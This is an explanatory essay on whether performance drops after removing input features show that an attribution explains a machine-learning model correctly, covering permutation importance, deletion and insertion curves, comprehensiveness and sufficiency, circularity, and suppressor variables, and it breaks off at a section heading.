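# Why a drop in performance after removing a feature does not show that an explanation is correct

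## Feature importance and the omission test

Feature attribution methods try to explain a machine-learning model's prediction by scoring how important each part of the input was. To check the scores, researchers usually run an omission test, in which they remove the highest-scoring parts, run the model again and record how much worse it does. Many of them take a large drop in performance as a sign that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model does. Whether a drop supports that conclusion depends on what the test measures, and several rather different procedures fit this description.

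### Models, features and attributions

A bank might want to predict which borrowers will repay. Its record of each past loan lists the borrower's income, existing debt, years in the current job and postcode, and whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm searches for a rule that predicts repayment well from the other four entries. The resulting rule is the trained model, which stays fixed after training and is what the bank applies to new applicants. The four entries are the model's features, and the outcome it predicts is its target. In a photograph the features are pixels or patches of pixels, and in a text they are words.

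The bank could read a simple rule to see how it uses each feature. A neural network may contain millions of numbers, and nobody can learn why it turned down a particular applicant by reading them. An attribution is a substitute for that reading that gives each feature a score. For one rejected applicant, it might give debt a score of 0.6, income 0.3, years in the job 0.1 and postcode 0. An attribution can also cover the model's behaviour over all applicants, with a single score for each column of the table.

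Different methods often give different scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means the same order of features and 0 means no relation). If two conflicting rankings answer the same question, at most one can have the right order. For a real network, nobody has a list of true scores to check the rankings against, so researchers use the omission test instead.

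### The omission-based definition

Behind the test stands a definition: a feature is important if removing or obscuring it makes the model perform worse. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe this as the most widely adopted notion of faithfulness. The formula needs one further term, the loss, which is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The simplest loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. Write f for the model, X for the features, Y for the target and S for the feature or features under study. Then

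importance of S = E[loss(f(X with S removed), Y)] − E[loss(f(X), Y)]

where E stands for the average over all the cases the model might meet. The first term is the expected loss with S removed and the second is the expected loss with S present. If the bank's model is wrong about 10 loans in 100 with the debt column and about 30 in 100 without it, the importance of debt is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. Merrick, in *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance*, derives the same difference from the standard theory of learning, in which training is a search for the model with the lowest expected loss. A feature's importance is then the amount by which that quantity rises when someone spoils the feature.

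The formula gives no number until the experimenter has fixed what S is, what goes in its place and what counts as doing worse.

S can be one column, one patch of an image or a group of features. In an omission test, the experimenter uses the attribution to choose S, removing whatever ranks highest and usually continuing down the ranking.

Most models accept only inputs of a fixed shape, so something has to replace a removed feature. The bank's model takes four numbers and cannot run on three. The replacement may be a zero, a grey patch, a blur, another borrower's value or content generated by a second model. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists fourteen ways of removing features among 26 published methods, and the choice can change the result. Text is easier because a word can be deleted without a replacement, although the remaining sentence may read oddly.

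The definition of importance is based on performance, which can only be measured against the true answer. Many omission tests instead record the model's own output, such as the probability it assigns to the class it originally predicted. These two measures can give different results. Suppose the model wrongly rejects a reliable borrower because of a large debt, and accepts the same borrower once the debt figure is removed. Removing debt changes the output greatly but reduces the loss, so the formula gives debt a negative importance in this case. Tests on the output have the advantage of needing no labelled data, and for correct predictions, the probability usually falls when the loss rises.

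### Permutation importance

The oldest form still in wide use applies the formula to a table, one column at a time. Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, models that combine many decision trees. Neural-network researchers had used a similar measure in the late 1990s, adding noise to an input and measuring how the error changed.

The experimenter runs the finished model on loans with known outcomes and records its loss. They then shuffle the debt column, which gives each borrower another borrower's debt and leaves income, job and postcode unchanged, and run the same model on the shuffled table. The rise in loss is the permutation importance of debt. Shuffling is a useful replacement rule because the column keeps exactly the same values, with the same average and spread. It removes only the connection between those values and the rest of the record, including the outcome.

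The result of a single shuffle depends on chance, so Merrick averages over repeated random replacements and reports a confidence interval. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, remove this randomness by giving every borrower the debt of every other borrower in turn. For 1,000 loans that makes 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 combinations, and where this is too many they match one half of the sample with the other half. They define the model's reliance on a feature as the loss after scrambling divided by the original loss, where others use the difference. In the example above, the loss rises from 0.10 to 0.30, so the model's reliance on debt is 3. A value of 1 means that scrambling the column does not change the loss. The value can fall below 1 if, for example, a model treats a feature as a good sign when it is a bad one, and so does better on scrambled values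 than on real ones.

All of this concerns one fixed model. Fisher and colleagues distinguish this from training a second model without the column, because comparing two models does not measure how much either one relies on that column.

### Pixel flipping and deletion curves

Images have many pixels, and a single one seldom matters, so tests for images remove features cumulatively, in the order that an attribution gives. Bach and colleagues described the first well-known version in 2015, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a network's output back through its layers and divides it among the pixels as relevance scores. To check these scores, the team took a network trained on handwritten digits, in which black pixels had the value 1 and white pixels −1, and flipped the signs of pixels,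 highest relevance scores first. The network's score for the correct digit fell sharply on average across 1,011 threes and 983 fours. It fell very slowly when they instead flipped the pixels with relevance scores closest to zero.

That contrast is good evidence that the scores separated pixels that mattered to the output from pixels that did not. It is weaker evidence about the effect of missing information, because flipping a pixel can add information as well as erase it. For example, flipping the highest-scoring blank pixels around a three added strokes that turned it into an eight.

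Colour photographs have no obvious opposite for each pixel. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) generalised the procedure by replacing squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, starting with the most relevant square. They replaced the top 100 squares, or 15.7% of each image, in 5,040 images from each of three collections, and measured the area over the perturbation curve. To calculate this area, they subtracted the output after each step from the original output and averaged the differences over all steps and images, counting the untouched image as step zero. A larger area means a steeper fall in the output. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced a metric called deletion. They plotted the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed and measured the area under the curve,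 so a smaller number is better.

A deletion curve can be computed by hand if the image has only four patches. Suppose the patches of a goldfish photograph contain the fish's body, its tail, gravel and water, and a classifier gives the whole picture a probability of 0.90 of being a goldfish. One attribution ranks the patches in that order, and another ranks them in reverse. For each ranking, the experimenter greys out the patches one at a time in order and records the probability after each step.

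| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body, tail, gravel, water | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Water, gravel, tail, body | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Each step removes a quarter of the image, so the area under the curve consists of four strips of width 0.25. The height of a strip is the average of the probabilities at its two edges. For the first ranking, the heights are 0.65, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, which add up to 1.20, so the area is 0.25 × 1.20 = 0.30. For the second, they are 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.35, which add up to 2.80, so the area is 0.70. The first ranking scores better on this test because its area is smaller.

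Samek and colleagues' measure leads to the same conclusion. The differences from 0.90 in the first row are 0, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.80, which average 0.56. The differences in the second row average 0.24.

An area of 0.30 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because some classifiers stop recognizing an image whichever parts are removed. Samek and colleagues therefore also removed squares in random order. Layer-wise relevance propagation beat this baseline by the most on all three image collections. A simpler method, which scores each pixel by how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in it, did worse than random order on one of them.

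The area also hides the shape of the curve. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compares three attribution methods by pixel flipping. One of them, Integrated Gradients, adds up the output's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a reference image to the real one. Its curve fell by far the fastest at first, then leveled off. Someone who cares only about the top few pixels could reasonably draw a different conclusion from this curve than someone who cares about the whole ranking.

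### Insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues paired deletion with a second metric, insertion, which starts from an image with its content removed and restores the pixels in order of importance. A good attribution makes the probability rise early, so for insertion a larger area under the curve is better. In the goldfish example, the probability is 0.10 for the all-grey picture. Restoring the body raises it to 0.60, the tail brings it to 0.80, the gravel brings it to 0.90, and the water adds nothing. The area under this curve is 0.70.

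These are the probabilities in the second row of the table, read from right to left, because restoring the most important patches first produces the same images as removing the least important patches first, in reverse order. Covert and colleagues describe insertion this way. If both curves use the same replacement rule, the deletion curve therefore tests whether the highest-ranked patches matter, and the insertion curve tests whether the classifier can do without the lowest-ranked ones. A ranking may do well on one test and badly on the other. Petsiuk and colleagues used constant grey for deletion but started insertion from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because sharp-edged shapes on a blank canvas can themselves suggest an object to the classifier.

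### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, the standard versions come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven language datasets in which people have marked the passages, called rationales, that support each answer. A model or an attribution method can also pick out a rationale, which is then graded with two scores. Let m(x) be the probability that the model assigns to its predicted class for the text x, and let r be the rationale.

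comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words that mattered should lower the probability. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because an adequate rationale alone should produce nearly the same output as the full text. Suppose a classifier of film reviews gives "the plot drags but the acting is superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and the rationale is "acting is superb". If the probability falls to 0.25 without these words, comprehensiveness is 0.65. If the probability is 0.96 with these words alone, sufficiency is −0.06, which is negative because the complaint about the plot is gone.

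Comprehensiveness and sufficiency amount to single points on a deletion curve and an insertion curve. When an attribution gives every word a score, someone has to decide how many of the top words make up the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues either use the average length of the human rationales for that dataset or average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They too report results for random scores, which are needed to interpret the others. On film reviews, random word scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330. LIME, which changes the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs, had 0.187 and 0.093. DeYoung and colleagues offered the two metrics as a starting point and wrote that how best to measure faithfulness was still an open question.

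### Omission as a source of attributions and as a test of them

So far omission has served mainly to grade attributions that came from somewhere else. It is also one of the most common ways of making them. In occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2014, one covers a patch of an image, notes how far the output falls and assigns that fall to the patch as its score. Permutation importance does the same for columns of a table. All 26 methods in Covert and colleagues' survey work by removing features in one way or another, and the simplest of them share one formula. If u(D) is the model's performance or output with the full set of features D, the score of feature i is

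a(i) = u(D) − u(D without i)

This is the omission-based definition again, applied to one feature at a time.

*RISE* uses omission both to produce an attribution and to evaluate it. Petsiuk and colleagues cover an image with many random masks, run the classifier on each masked version and average the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high. A pixel therefore scores high if the probability tends to be high when that pixel is visible. They then evaluate the attribution by deletion and insertion, which also measure the probability while parts of the image are covered.

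The overlap gives some attributions an advantage. Suppose someone scores features by removing them one at a time, then draws a deletion curve with the same replacement rule and the same output. The top-ranked feature is by construction the one whose removal causes the largest drop, so no other attribution can do better on the first step. Another attribution can do better on later steps, because removing several features together may have effects that single removals do not reveal. In an experiment on 100 handwritten digits, Covert and colleagues replaced missing pixels with zeros both to make the attributions and to test them. They measured the loss, so a higher deletion score was better. One-at-a-time removal scored 4.8. Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added, scored 10.3. Covert and colleagues explain the strong performance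 of Shapley values by noting that deletion curves are also based on feature sets of every size. They also warn that seemingly neutral tests tend to favour attributions that remove features in the same way.

The results in *ERASER* are open to a similar suspicion. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets, ahead of scores based on gradients and on attention, the weights a network uses to combine its words. It was also the only one of the three methods that works as the test does, by altering the input and observing the output. LIME may have found the words that mattered most to these models, or it may have scored well because it resembles the test. The scores cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

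Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, search directly for the set of words with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness. On six text-classification datasets, their parallel local search, which improves several candidate sets at once, was the only method that consistently beat a random search with the same computing budget. It led the second-best method by up to 17 points on comprehensiveness. Searching this way is an effective means of scoring well on the test, but the test can then no longer serve as an independent check on what the search finds. Wilming and colleagues go further and regard faithfulness metrics as explanation methods themselves. On that view, a good score means that an attribution agrees with an omission-based one, and the score is only as meaningful as the definition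 of importance that the metric uses.

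## The argument for omission as the standard, and what "relies on" means

If faithfulness metrics are themselves explanation methods, as Wilming and colleagues hold, researchers need a reason to grade other explanations against them. They have good practical reasons, but they also need an argument that connects a drop in performance to whether an explanation is correct. That argument depends on what it means for a model to rely on a feature.

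### Why researchers use the test

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) observe in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that real data have no true attribution scores to check against, so researchers fall back on either faithfulness metrics or human judgement.

Having people judge explanations takes time, and they can reject a correct one. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) mentions a skin-cancer detector that may work by detecting surgical markings in the image. A doctor who outlines the relevant part of such an image will outline the lesion, so an attribution that correctly points to the markings will look wrong.

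Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, measured a similar mismatch. They trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage of text, and it reached 65.7% accuracy. When they blanked out the questions, leaving only the passages and the possible answers, the model gave the same answer as before in 64.0% of cases. A human annotator would surely mark the question as essential, so human markings are a poor guide to what this model needed. This small omission test shows that the model could often do without the question, but the model may still have used the question when it was there.

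Asking people to rate finished explanations also has problems. Haufe and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that people accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it is correct.

An omission test needs no annotators, so a researcher can run it automatically on thousands of inputs. It is also an experiment on the model itself, because the researcher changes the input while keeping the model fixed. Any change in the output must therefore come from how the model processes that input.

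### A recent example

Researchers still report success on omission tests as evidence of faithfulness. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, studied language models that write out several steps before answering. Earlier methods scored each sentence of the prompt by its direct effect on the answer. Their method, CAGE, also counts indirect effects, in which a prompt sentence influences an early step that then influences the answer. It can be combined with any existing attribution method.

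To test CAGE, Walker and Ewetz overwrote the sentences of the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. They compared five attribution methods with and without CAGE, in 40 comparisons on two datasets of facts and multi-step questions and 40 on arithmetic problems. The version with CAGE did better in all 80, by an average of 11% in the first 40 and 16% on the arithmetic problems. They concluded that these results "indicate that CAGE better captures the causal reasoning" of the models.

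The arithmetic problems allowed a second check without removal. Walker and Ewetz had inserted the filler "Unrelated sentence." between the real sentences, so they knew which sentences a solver needs. They counted how many of the needed sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the total score. CAGE did better in 17 of the 20 comparisons, so the two checks mostly gave the same result here.

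The two checks agree less well about the methods that CAGE builds on. On one of the four models, Qwen 3 4B, Integrated Gradients without CAGE covered 38% of the needed sentences, and a method that removes one sentence at a time covered 19%. The order was reversed on the deletion test, where a lower area is better: Integrated Gradients scored 0.31 and sentence removal scored 0.24. The coverage measure also has a weakness, because it assumes that the model used every needed sentence about equally. But the two checks cannot both have ranked these methods correctly. Someone who prefers the deletion test's ranking needs a reason to think that a faster fall in probability means a more correct explanation.

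### The argument in four premises

That reason can be written as an argument with four premises.

1. A correct explanation ranks features by how far the model relies on them.
2. If the model relies on a feature, removing it lowers performance.
3. If removing a feature lowers performance, the model relies on it in the sense that readers care about.
4. Removing a feature takes that feature away and changes nothing else.

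The conclusion is that, of two attributions, the one whose top-ranked features cause the larger drop is closer to correct.

The goal set by Premise 1 assumes that a single ranking of features can describe what the model does. For a deletion or insertion curve, this means the best set of ten features must contain the best set of nine, and so on down. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, call this condition monotonicity. They concede that it is arguably unrealistic for many real models, but point out that anyone who draws a single map of feature importance assumes it.

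Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse because they are converses of each other. Samek and colleagues expected performance to fall steeply when the most relevant pixels were flipped first (premise 2), and they took a steep fall as the sign of an informative attribution (premise 3). Someone who accepts only premise 2 can fault an attribution when removing its top features makes no difference, but can conclude nothing from a drop. Comparing two attributions by the size of the drop also requires assuming that a larger drop means greater reliance.

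Premise 4 is about the procedure. A grey patch hides the goldfish but also adds something new to the picture, and the classifier may respond to the patch rather than to the goldfish's absence. The other three premises depend on the meaning of "relies on".

### Four senses of reliance

Saying that the bank's model relies on debt could mean four things. First, changing only the debt figure changes the model's output, which is output dependence. Second, the model predicts repayment better with the debt column than without it, which makes debt useful to the model. Third, debt alone is statistically associated with repayment, which makes it informative whether or not any model uses it. Fourth, changing a borrower's actual debt changes whether that borrower repays, which is a causal effect on the target and also does not depend on the model.

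These properties often occur together, which makes it easy to treat them as one. The table gives some cases in which they come apart.

| Feature and model | Output depends on it | Useful | Informative | Affects the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, in the bank's model | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Barometer reading, in a model that forecasts storms | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Age, in a model that uses it to correct blood pressure | yes | yes | no | no |
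| Coin toss, in a faulty model | yes | no | no | no |
| Income, in a model that looks only at debt | no | no | yes | yes |

A falling barometer predicts a storm, but moving its needle doesn't cause one. The row on age comes from an example by Haufe and colleagues, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so the model has to adjust the reading for age, which makes age a suppressor variable.

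Output dependence also differs from the effect of changing the feature in the real world. Editing the income figure on a form leaves the debt figure unchanged, whereas a real pay rise might let the borrower pay off some of the debt. Haufe and colleagues construct an extreme case in which a real change in one feature always shifts another by an offsetting amount, so the output stays the same even though the model gives weight to both.

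Readers of explanations want different things from this list. In Haufe and colleagues' examples, a developer who wants to discard unused inputs needs to know which features the model uses. A physician may want to know whether a feature has a genuine biological connection to the disease. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change, and usually hopes the change will improve their real chance of repaying the loan as well as the model's estimate of it. Haufe and colleagues call it irresponsible to apply advice derived from the model's output to the real outcome. Sarpong and Commey also say that confusing attributions with causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

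Fisher and colleagues use the term "model reliance" rather than "importance" to make clear that they mean how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. This is the right quantity for some purposes, such as identifying which columns a bank should measure most precisely.

If removal changes one input and nothing else, a drop in a fixed model's performance shows that the model's output depends on the feature, because some outputs must have changed. It also shows that the feature is useful, by definition. It does not show that the feature is informative or that it affects the target, since removing age or the barometer reading would also cause a drop. Premise 3 therefore holds for a reader who wants to know what helps the model predict, but not for a physician looking for risk factors.

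### A coin that decides every output

Premise 2 fails for a different reason. It is true by definition if "relies on" means "finds useful". But people who ask what a model relies on often want to know what determines its decisions, and a feature can determine every decision without improving the model's performance.

Let the target y be 1 or −1 with equal probability. The feature x1 always equals y, so a model could predict perfectly by copying it. The feature x3 is also 1 or −1 with equal probability, but is independent of y. The model outputs the sign of x1 + 2·x3. There are four possible combinations of x1 and x3.

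| y and x1 | x3 (coin) | x1 + 2·x3 | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | no |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 | yes |

The output equals the coin in every row because the coin has twice the weight of x1. The model is right half of the time, by chance.

If the coin is removed by setting it to zero, the model outputs the sign of x1, which is y, and its accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. If x1 is set to zero instead, the model outputs the sign of 2·x3, which is the coin again, and accuracy stays at 50%. Using the error rate, the omission-based definition gives the coin an importance of 0 − 0.50 = −0.50 and x1 an importance of 0.50 − 0.50 = 0. It therefore ranks the coin below x1, even though the coin determines every output of the original model and x1 never changes any of them.

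A deletion curve for accuracy leads to the same mistake. If an attribution ranks the coin first, accuracy goes from 50% to 100% and then back to 50%, when both features are gone and the model can only guess. The area under this curve is 0.75. If an attribution ranks x1 first, accuracy stays at 50% throughout and the area is 0.50. A smaller area counts as better, so the wrong ranking scores better.

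The exact numbers depend on the replacement rule. If the experimenter shuffles the coin column instead of setting it to zero, a value the coin never takes, the model still follows a random coin and is still right half the time. Fisher and colleagues' ratio is then 0.50/0.50 = 1, which they interpret as no reliance. Neither rule produces the drop that premise 2 predicts.

Good training should avoid producing such a model. Fisher and colleagues note that when a model does better on scrambled values of a feature, there is often another model that performs at least as well and does not rely on that feature. But people ask for explanations partly because they suspect that training went wrong or that conditions have since changed. Suppose the skin-cancer detector was trained on images from a hospital where surgeons marked only suspicious lesions, and is then used in a clinic where staff mark lesions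 at random. The ink may now decide many diagnoses even though it carries no information, and erasing it would improve accuracy. An omission test based on accuracy would rank the ink last, although it is the feature the clinic most needs to know about.

### Measuring the output instead

The natural reply is to measure how much the output changes and ignore accuracy. Setting the coin to zero changes the output in the second and third rows of the table, which is half of all cases, while setting x1 to zero never changes it. This measure ranks the coin first, which is correct if we want to know what determines the model's decisions.

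Many researchers already run the test this way, and Covert and colleagues treat the choice between measuring output and measuring loss as independent of the replacement rule.

The reply makes premise 2 hold in the coin example by changing "performance" to "output". The premise is then roughly that if the output depends on a feature, removing the feature changes the output. There are still exceptions, such as when another feature carries the same information and the model needs only one of them. The reply does not fix premise 3 for a reader who wants to know about the target. The coin now has the highest score, and a reader who concludes from that score that the coin helps to predict y will be badly misled. Measuring only the size of the change in output also hides whether a feature helps or harms the prediction.

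A large change in output can also have causes other than a good ranking. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examined a sufficiency test for language models that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. The test compares the model's probabilities for every possible next word before and after the removal, and a higher result is better. When attribution scores are higher overall, the test keeps more words and changes the model's output less. On film reviews, it kept an average of 80 words with random scores and 18 with Integrated Gradients. The random scores got a result of 0.132, better than six of the seven real attributions.

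Huang and Chan then rescaled the scores so that every attribution kept the same expected share of words. Averaged over five datasets, random scores now came last on sufficiency for both main models. But on the matching comprehensiveness test, random scores still beat three of the eight real attributions with one model and two with the other. Huang and Chan leave open whether the attributions put the top words in the wrong order or the models need most of the text to do the task.

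*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports a similar problem with existing image tests of this kind, which often have difficulty distinguishing real attributions from randomly generated ones. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, found that the area over the perturbation curve varies so much between models that using it to compare them can lead to false conclusions about faithfulness.

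### The circularity objection

Even when they measure the output, omission tests still favor attributions computed by omission, which can make the tests look circular.

Zhou and Shah prove that no attribution can beat occlusion on two tests, whatever the model is like inside. The first test measures whether removing the top-ranked word changes the model's decision. The second removes each word separately and calculates the rank correlation between the resulting changes in the model's output and the attribution's scores. Occlusion's scores are those changes, so its correlation is exactly 1.

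Ju and colleagues generalize the objection. Like Wilming and colleagues, they regard an omission test as itself an attribution method, and they argue that it measures the similarity between two attribution methods instead of faithfulness. They demonstrated this on a classifier of film-review sentences, using three attribution methods that handle missing words differently. Leave-one-out, which is occlusion applied to words, deletes a word. Marg replaces it with other words that a language model considers likely in that position. HEDGE scores a phrase by covering the rest of the sentence with padding tokens. Ju and colleagues tested each method with all three ways of removing words. In the padding test, they covered the words that each attribution ranked as unimportant. Higher numbers are better in every column.

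| Attribution method | Test deletes words | Test substitutes likely words | Test pads unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method wins the test that resembles it most, so a researcher could make any of the three come first by choosing the replacement rule. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to compare attributions. That conclusion is stronger than their results require, because the deletion and substitution tests agree that HEDGE comes last. But the results do undermine any claim to first place that depends on a single replacement rule.

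Walker and Ewetz's evaluation has the same kind of overlap. Two of their five underlying methods replace prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, and so does their test. This makes those two methods' lead over the others hard to interpret. The overlap matters less for CAGE, because each comparison uses the same underlying method with and without CAGE, and both versions share whatever advantage the overlap gives. CAGE also won with methods that do not remove anything, such as Integrated Gradients. Circularity is therefore a poor explanation of the 80 wins, although the wins show only that CAGE better predicts the effects of removing sentences.

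### Grading by a definition

Defenders of omission tests can accept the overlap and deny that it is a fault. If relying on a feature means that removing it has an effect, then an attribution computed by omission does well because it calculates the right thing. A definition can be used to grade approximations of itself, just as people judge an opinion poll by how close it comes to the election result. Nobody calls that circular because a poll is a small election.

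Such grading is useful because the full calculation is often impossible. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, when averaged over every number of removed words, depend only on the order in which an attribution ranks the words. In principle, one could try every order and keep the best, but a 19-word sentence, the average length in Zhou and Shah's experiment, has 19! (about 120 quadrillion) orders. Zhou and Shah instead built the ranking one word at a time, keeping the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step.

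They scored each attribution by its comprehensiveness minus its sufficiency, so higher is better. Their search scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for an approximation of Shapley values and 0.006 for random scores. Occlusion scored 0.469, slightly below Integrated Gradients, although no method can beat it on the two tests that remove single words. Anyone who defends omission as the standard by appealing to a definition of "relies on" therefore has to say which removals the definition covers.

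Zhou and Shah also considered Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. A search might find rankings that exploit quirks of the metric or push the model into strange behaviour. Their checks for this matter more than the winning score. They found no strong evidence of strange behaviour, and their search also did well on average on several other omission metrics and was competitive on tests with known answers.

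Møller and colleagues apply the same reasoning to images. They argue that if an attribution should have a good deletion and insertion score, the principled approach is to optimize that score directly. They trained a second network to predict a ranking of the pixels from an image classifier's internal activity. During training, they kept the top-ranked pixels, replaced the rest, and adjusted the second network so that the classifier's original answer still had a high probability. They randomly varied the number of pixels they kept in order to train the whole ranking rather than one cutoff.

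Averaged over four classifiers, the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve was 0.494 for this method and 0.422 for Møller and colleagues' run of *RISE*. The new method took 0.004 seconds per attribution, while *RISE* took about 13 seconds. This is a good use of a definition as a grading standard, because users can see how much accuracy they lose with a fast approximation. The loss is sometimes large, as on one of the four classifiers, where the new method ranked fifth, 0.139 behind *RISE*. Møller and colleagues suggest that a network that only predicts the ranking can sometimes focus on the wrong area.

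They also repeated the test on one classifier with noise, zeros and blur as replacements. The scores changed considerably, but the three methods they compared stayed in the same order, whereas the order changed in Ju and colleagues' experiment. This is weak evidence for their own method, because they had trained it with the same three replacements. The finding that *RISE* beat Integrated Gradients under all three is more informative.

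The defence answers the charge of circularity, but it limits what a high score can show. Once reliance means the effect of omission, a high score shows that an attribution approximates that effect well, but not that the effect is the right thing to approximate. Other definitions could be defended in the same way. Someone who defined importance as the sensitivity of the output to tiny changes in the input could grade every attribution by its distance from the gradient, and gradient-based attributions would then score best. Zhou and Shah make the general point that, for any explanation method, one can construct a metric on which that method comes first. They conclude that researchers should judge explanations by whether they demonstrably help people with a practical task.

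## Features that help without carrying information about the target

Suppressor variables, such as age in the blood pressure example, are independent of the target but improve prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Removing a suppressor makes a good model worse, so the omission-based definition counts it as important, even though it cannot predict the target on its own.

### How an uninformative feature can help

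To put numbers on Haufe and colleagues' example, suppose the disease raises blood pressure by 20 points and is equally common at all ages, and that healthy blood pressure averages 115 at age 30 and 135 at age 70. A reading of 135 is a warning sign in a 30-year-old but normal in a 70-year-old. Age alone does not help predict who is ill. But a model given both age and blood pressure can subtract the normal pressure for the patient's age from the reading, and the difference predicts the disease better than the reading alone. Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors are widespread in real data, and suggest that lighting and weather could be suppressors in photographs.

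Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a similar example with a full set of equations. A patient ignores the doctor's instructions and eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. The result of the test is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. Carbohydrate intake averages 60, with a standard deviation of 25, and is independent of diabetes. The noise has a standard deviation of 10.

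Suppose two patients both have a glucose reading of 135. The first ate 30 units of carbohydrates at breakfast, which account for 12 points of the reading, and the second ate 100 units, which account for 40. By Bayes' rule, the probability of diabetes is 99.6% for the first patient and 0.3% for the second. Breakfast carries no information about diabetes by itself, but it carries a great deal in combination with the glucose reading.

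This happens because glucose is a collider, a variable with two separate causes, here diabetes and breakfast. The two causes are independent among patients in general, but among patients with the same high reading, those who ate a large breakfast are less likely to have diabetes, because the breakfast accounts for the reading.

A model that calculates these probabilities and diagnoses diabetes when a patient's probability exceeds 50% is wrong about 1.5% of patients. If an experimenter replaces every patient's carbohydrate intake with the average of 60, the error rate rises to 5.6%. Under the omission-based definition, the importance of carbohydrates is 0.056 − 0.015 = 0.041.

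Martin and Haufe note that statisticians have defined suppressors in several ways, some of them contradictory. Their definition covers any feature connected to the target through a collider, including features that are also informative. The narrower definition, which requires independence from the target, gives a clearer test case, because any explanation that presents such a feature as evidence about the target is wrong.

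### The simplest case

The standard example comes from brain research. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two measurement channels. One records the brain signal of interest mixed with a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the disturbance. Let the target y be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the disturbance d follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independent of y. The two features are

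x1 = y + d

x2 = d

A model that calculates x1 − x2 gets y + d − d = y, so it is always right. If an experimenter sets x2 to zero, the output becomes y + d, and the model predicts 1 if this is positive and −1 if it is negative. When y is 1, the prediction is wrong if d is below −1, which happens 16% of the time. When y is −1, the prediction is wrong if d is above 1, which is equally likely, so accuracy falls to 84%.

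Shuffling x2 does more damage because the model then subtracts another case's disturbance, d′. Its output is y + d − d′, which contains both disturbances, so the variance of the noise is 2 instead of 1.

| Input to the model | Output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | y | 100% |
| x1, with x2 set to zero | y + d | 84% |
| x1, with x2 shuffled | y + d − d′ | 76% |
| x2, with x1 set to zero | −d | 50% |

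Replacing x2 with zeros raises the model's error rate by 0.16, and shuffling x2 raises it by 0.24. Yet no model could do better than chance with x2 alone, because d has the same distribution whether y is 1 or −1.

A new model trained without x2 also reaches only 84% accuracy, so the drop does not occur just because the old model was built for two features and now has to work with one. Suppose x1 = 0.4. This could be 1 − 0.6 or −1 + 1.4, and there is no way to tell which from x1 alone. The smaller disturbance is more likely, so the best guess is that y is 1. In general, the best rule is to predict the sign of x1, which the old model already does once x2 is set to zero.

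The size of the drop depends on the amount of noise in x1. Accuracy without x2 is 98% if the noise is half as large and 69% if it is twice as large. The importance of x2 therefore ranges from 0.02 to 0.31 in these examples, although x2 is independent of the target in all of them.

### The general two-feature model

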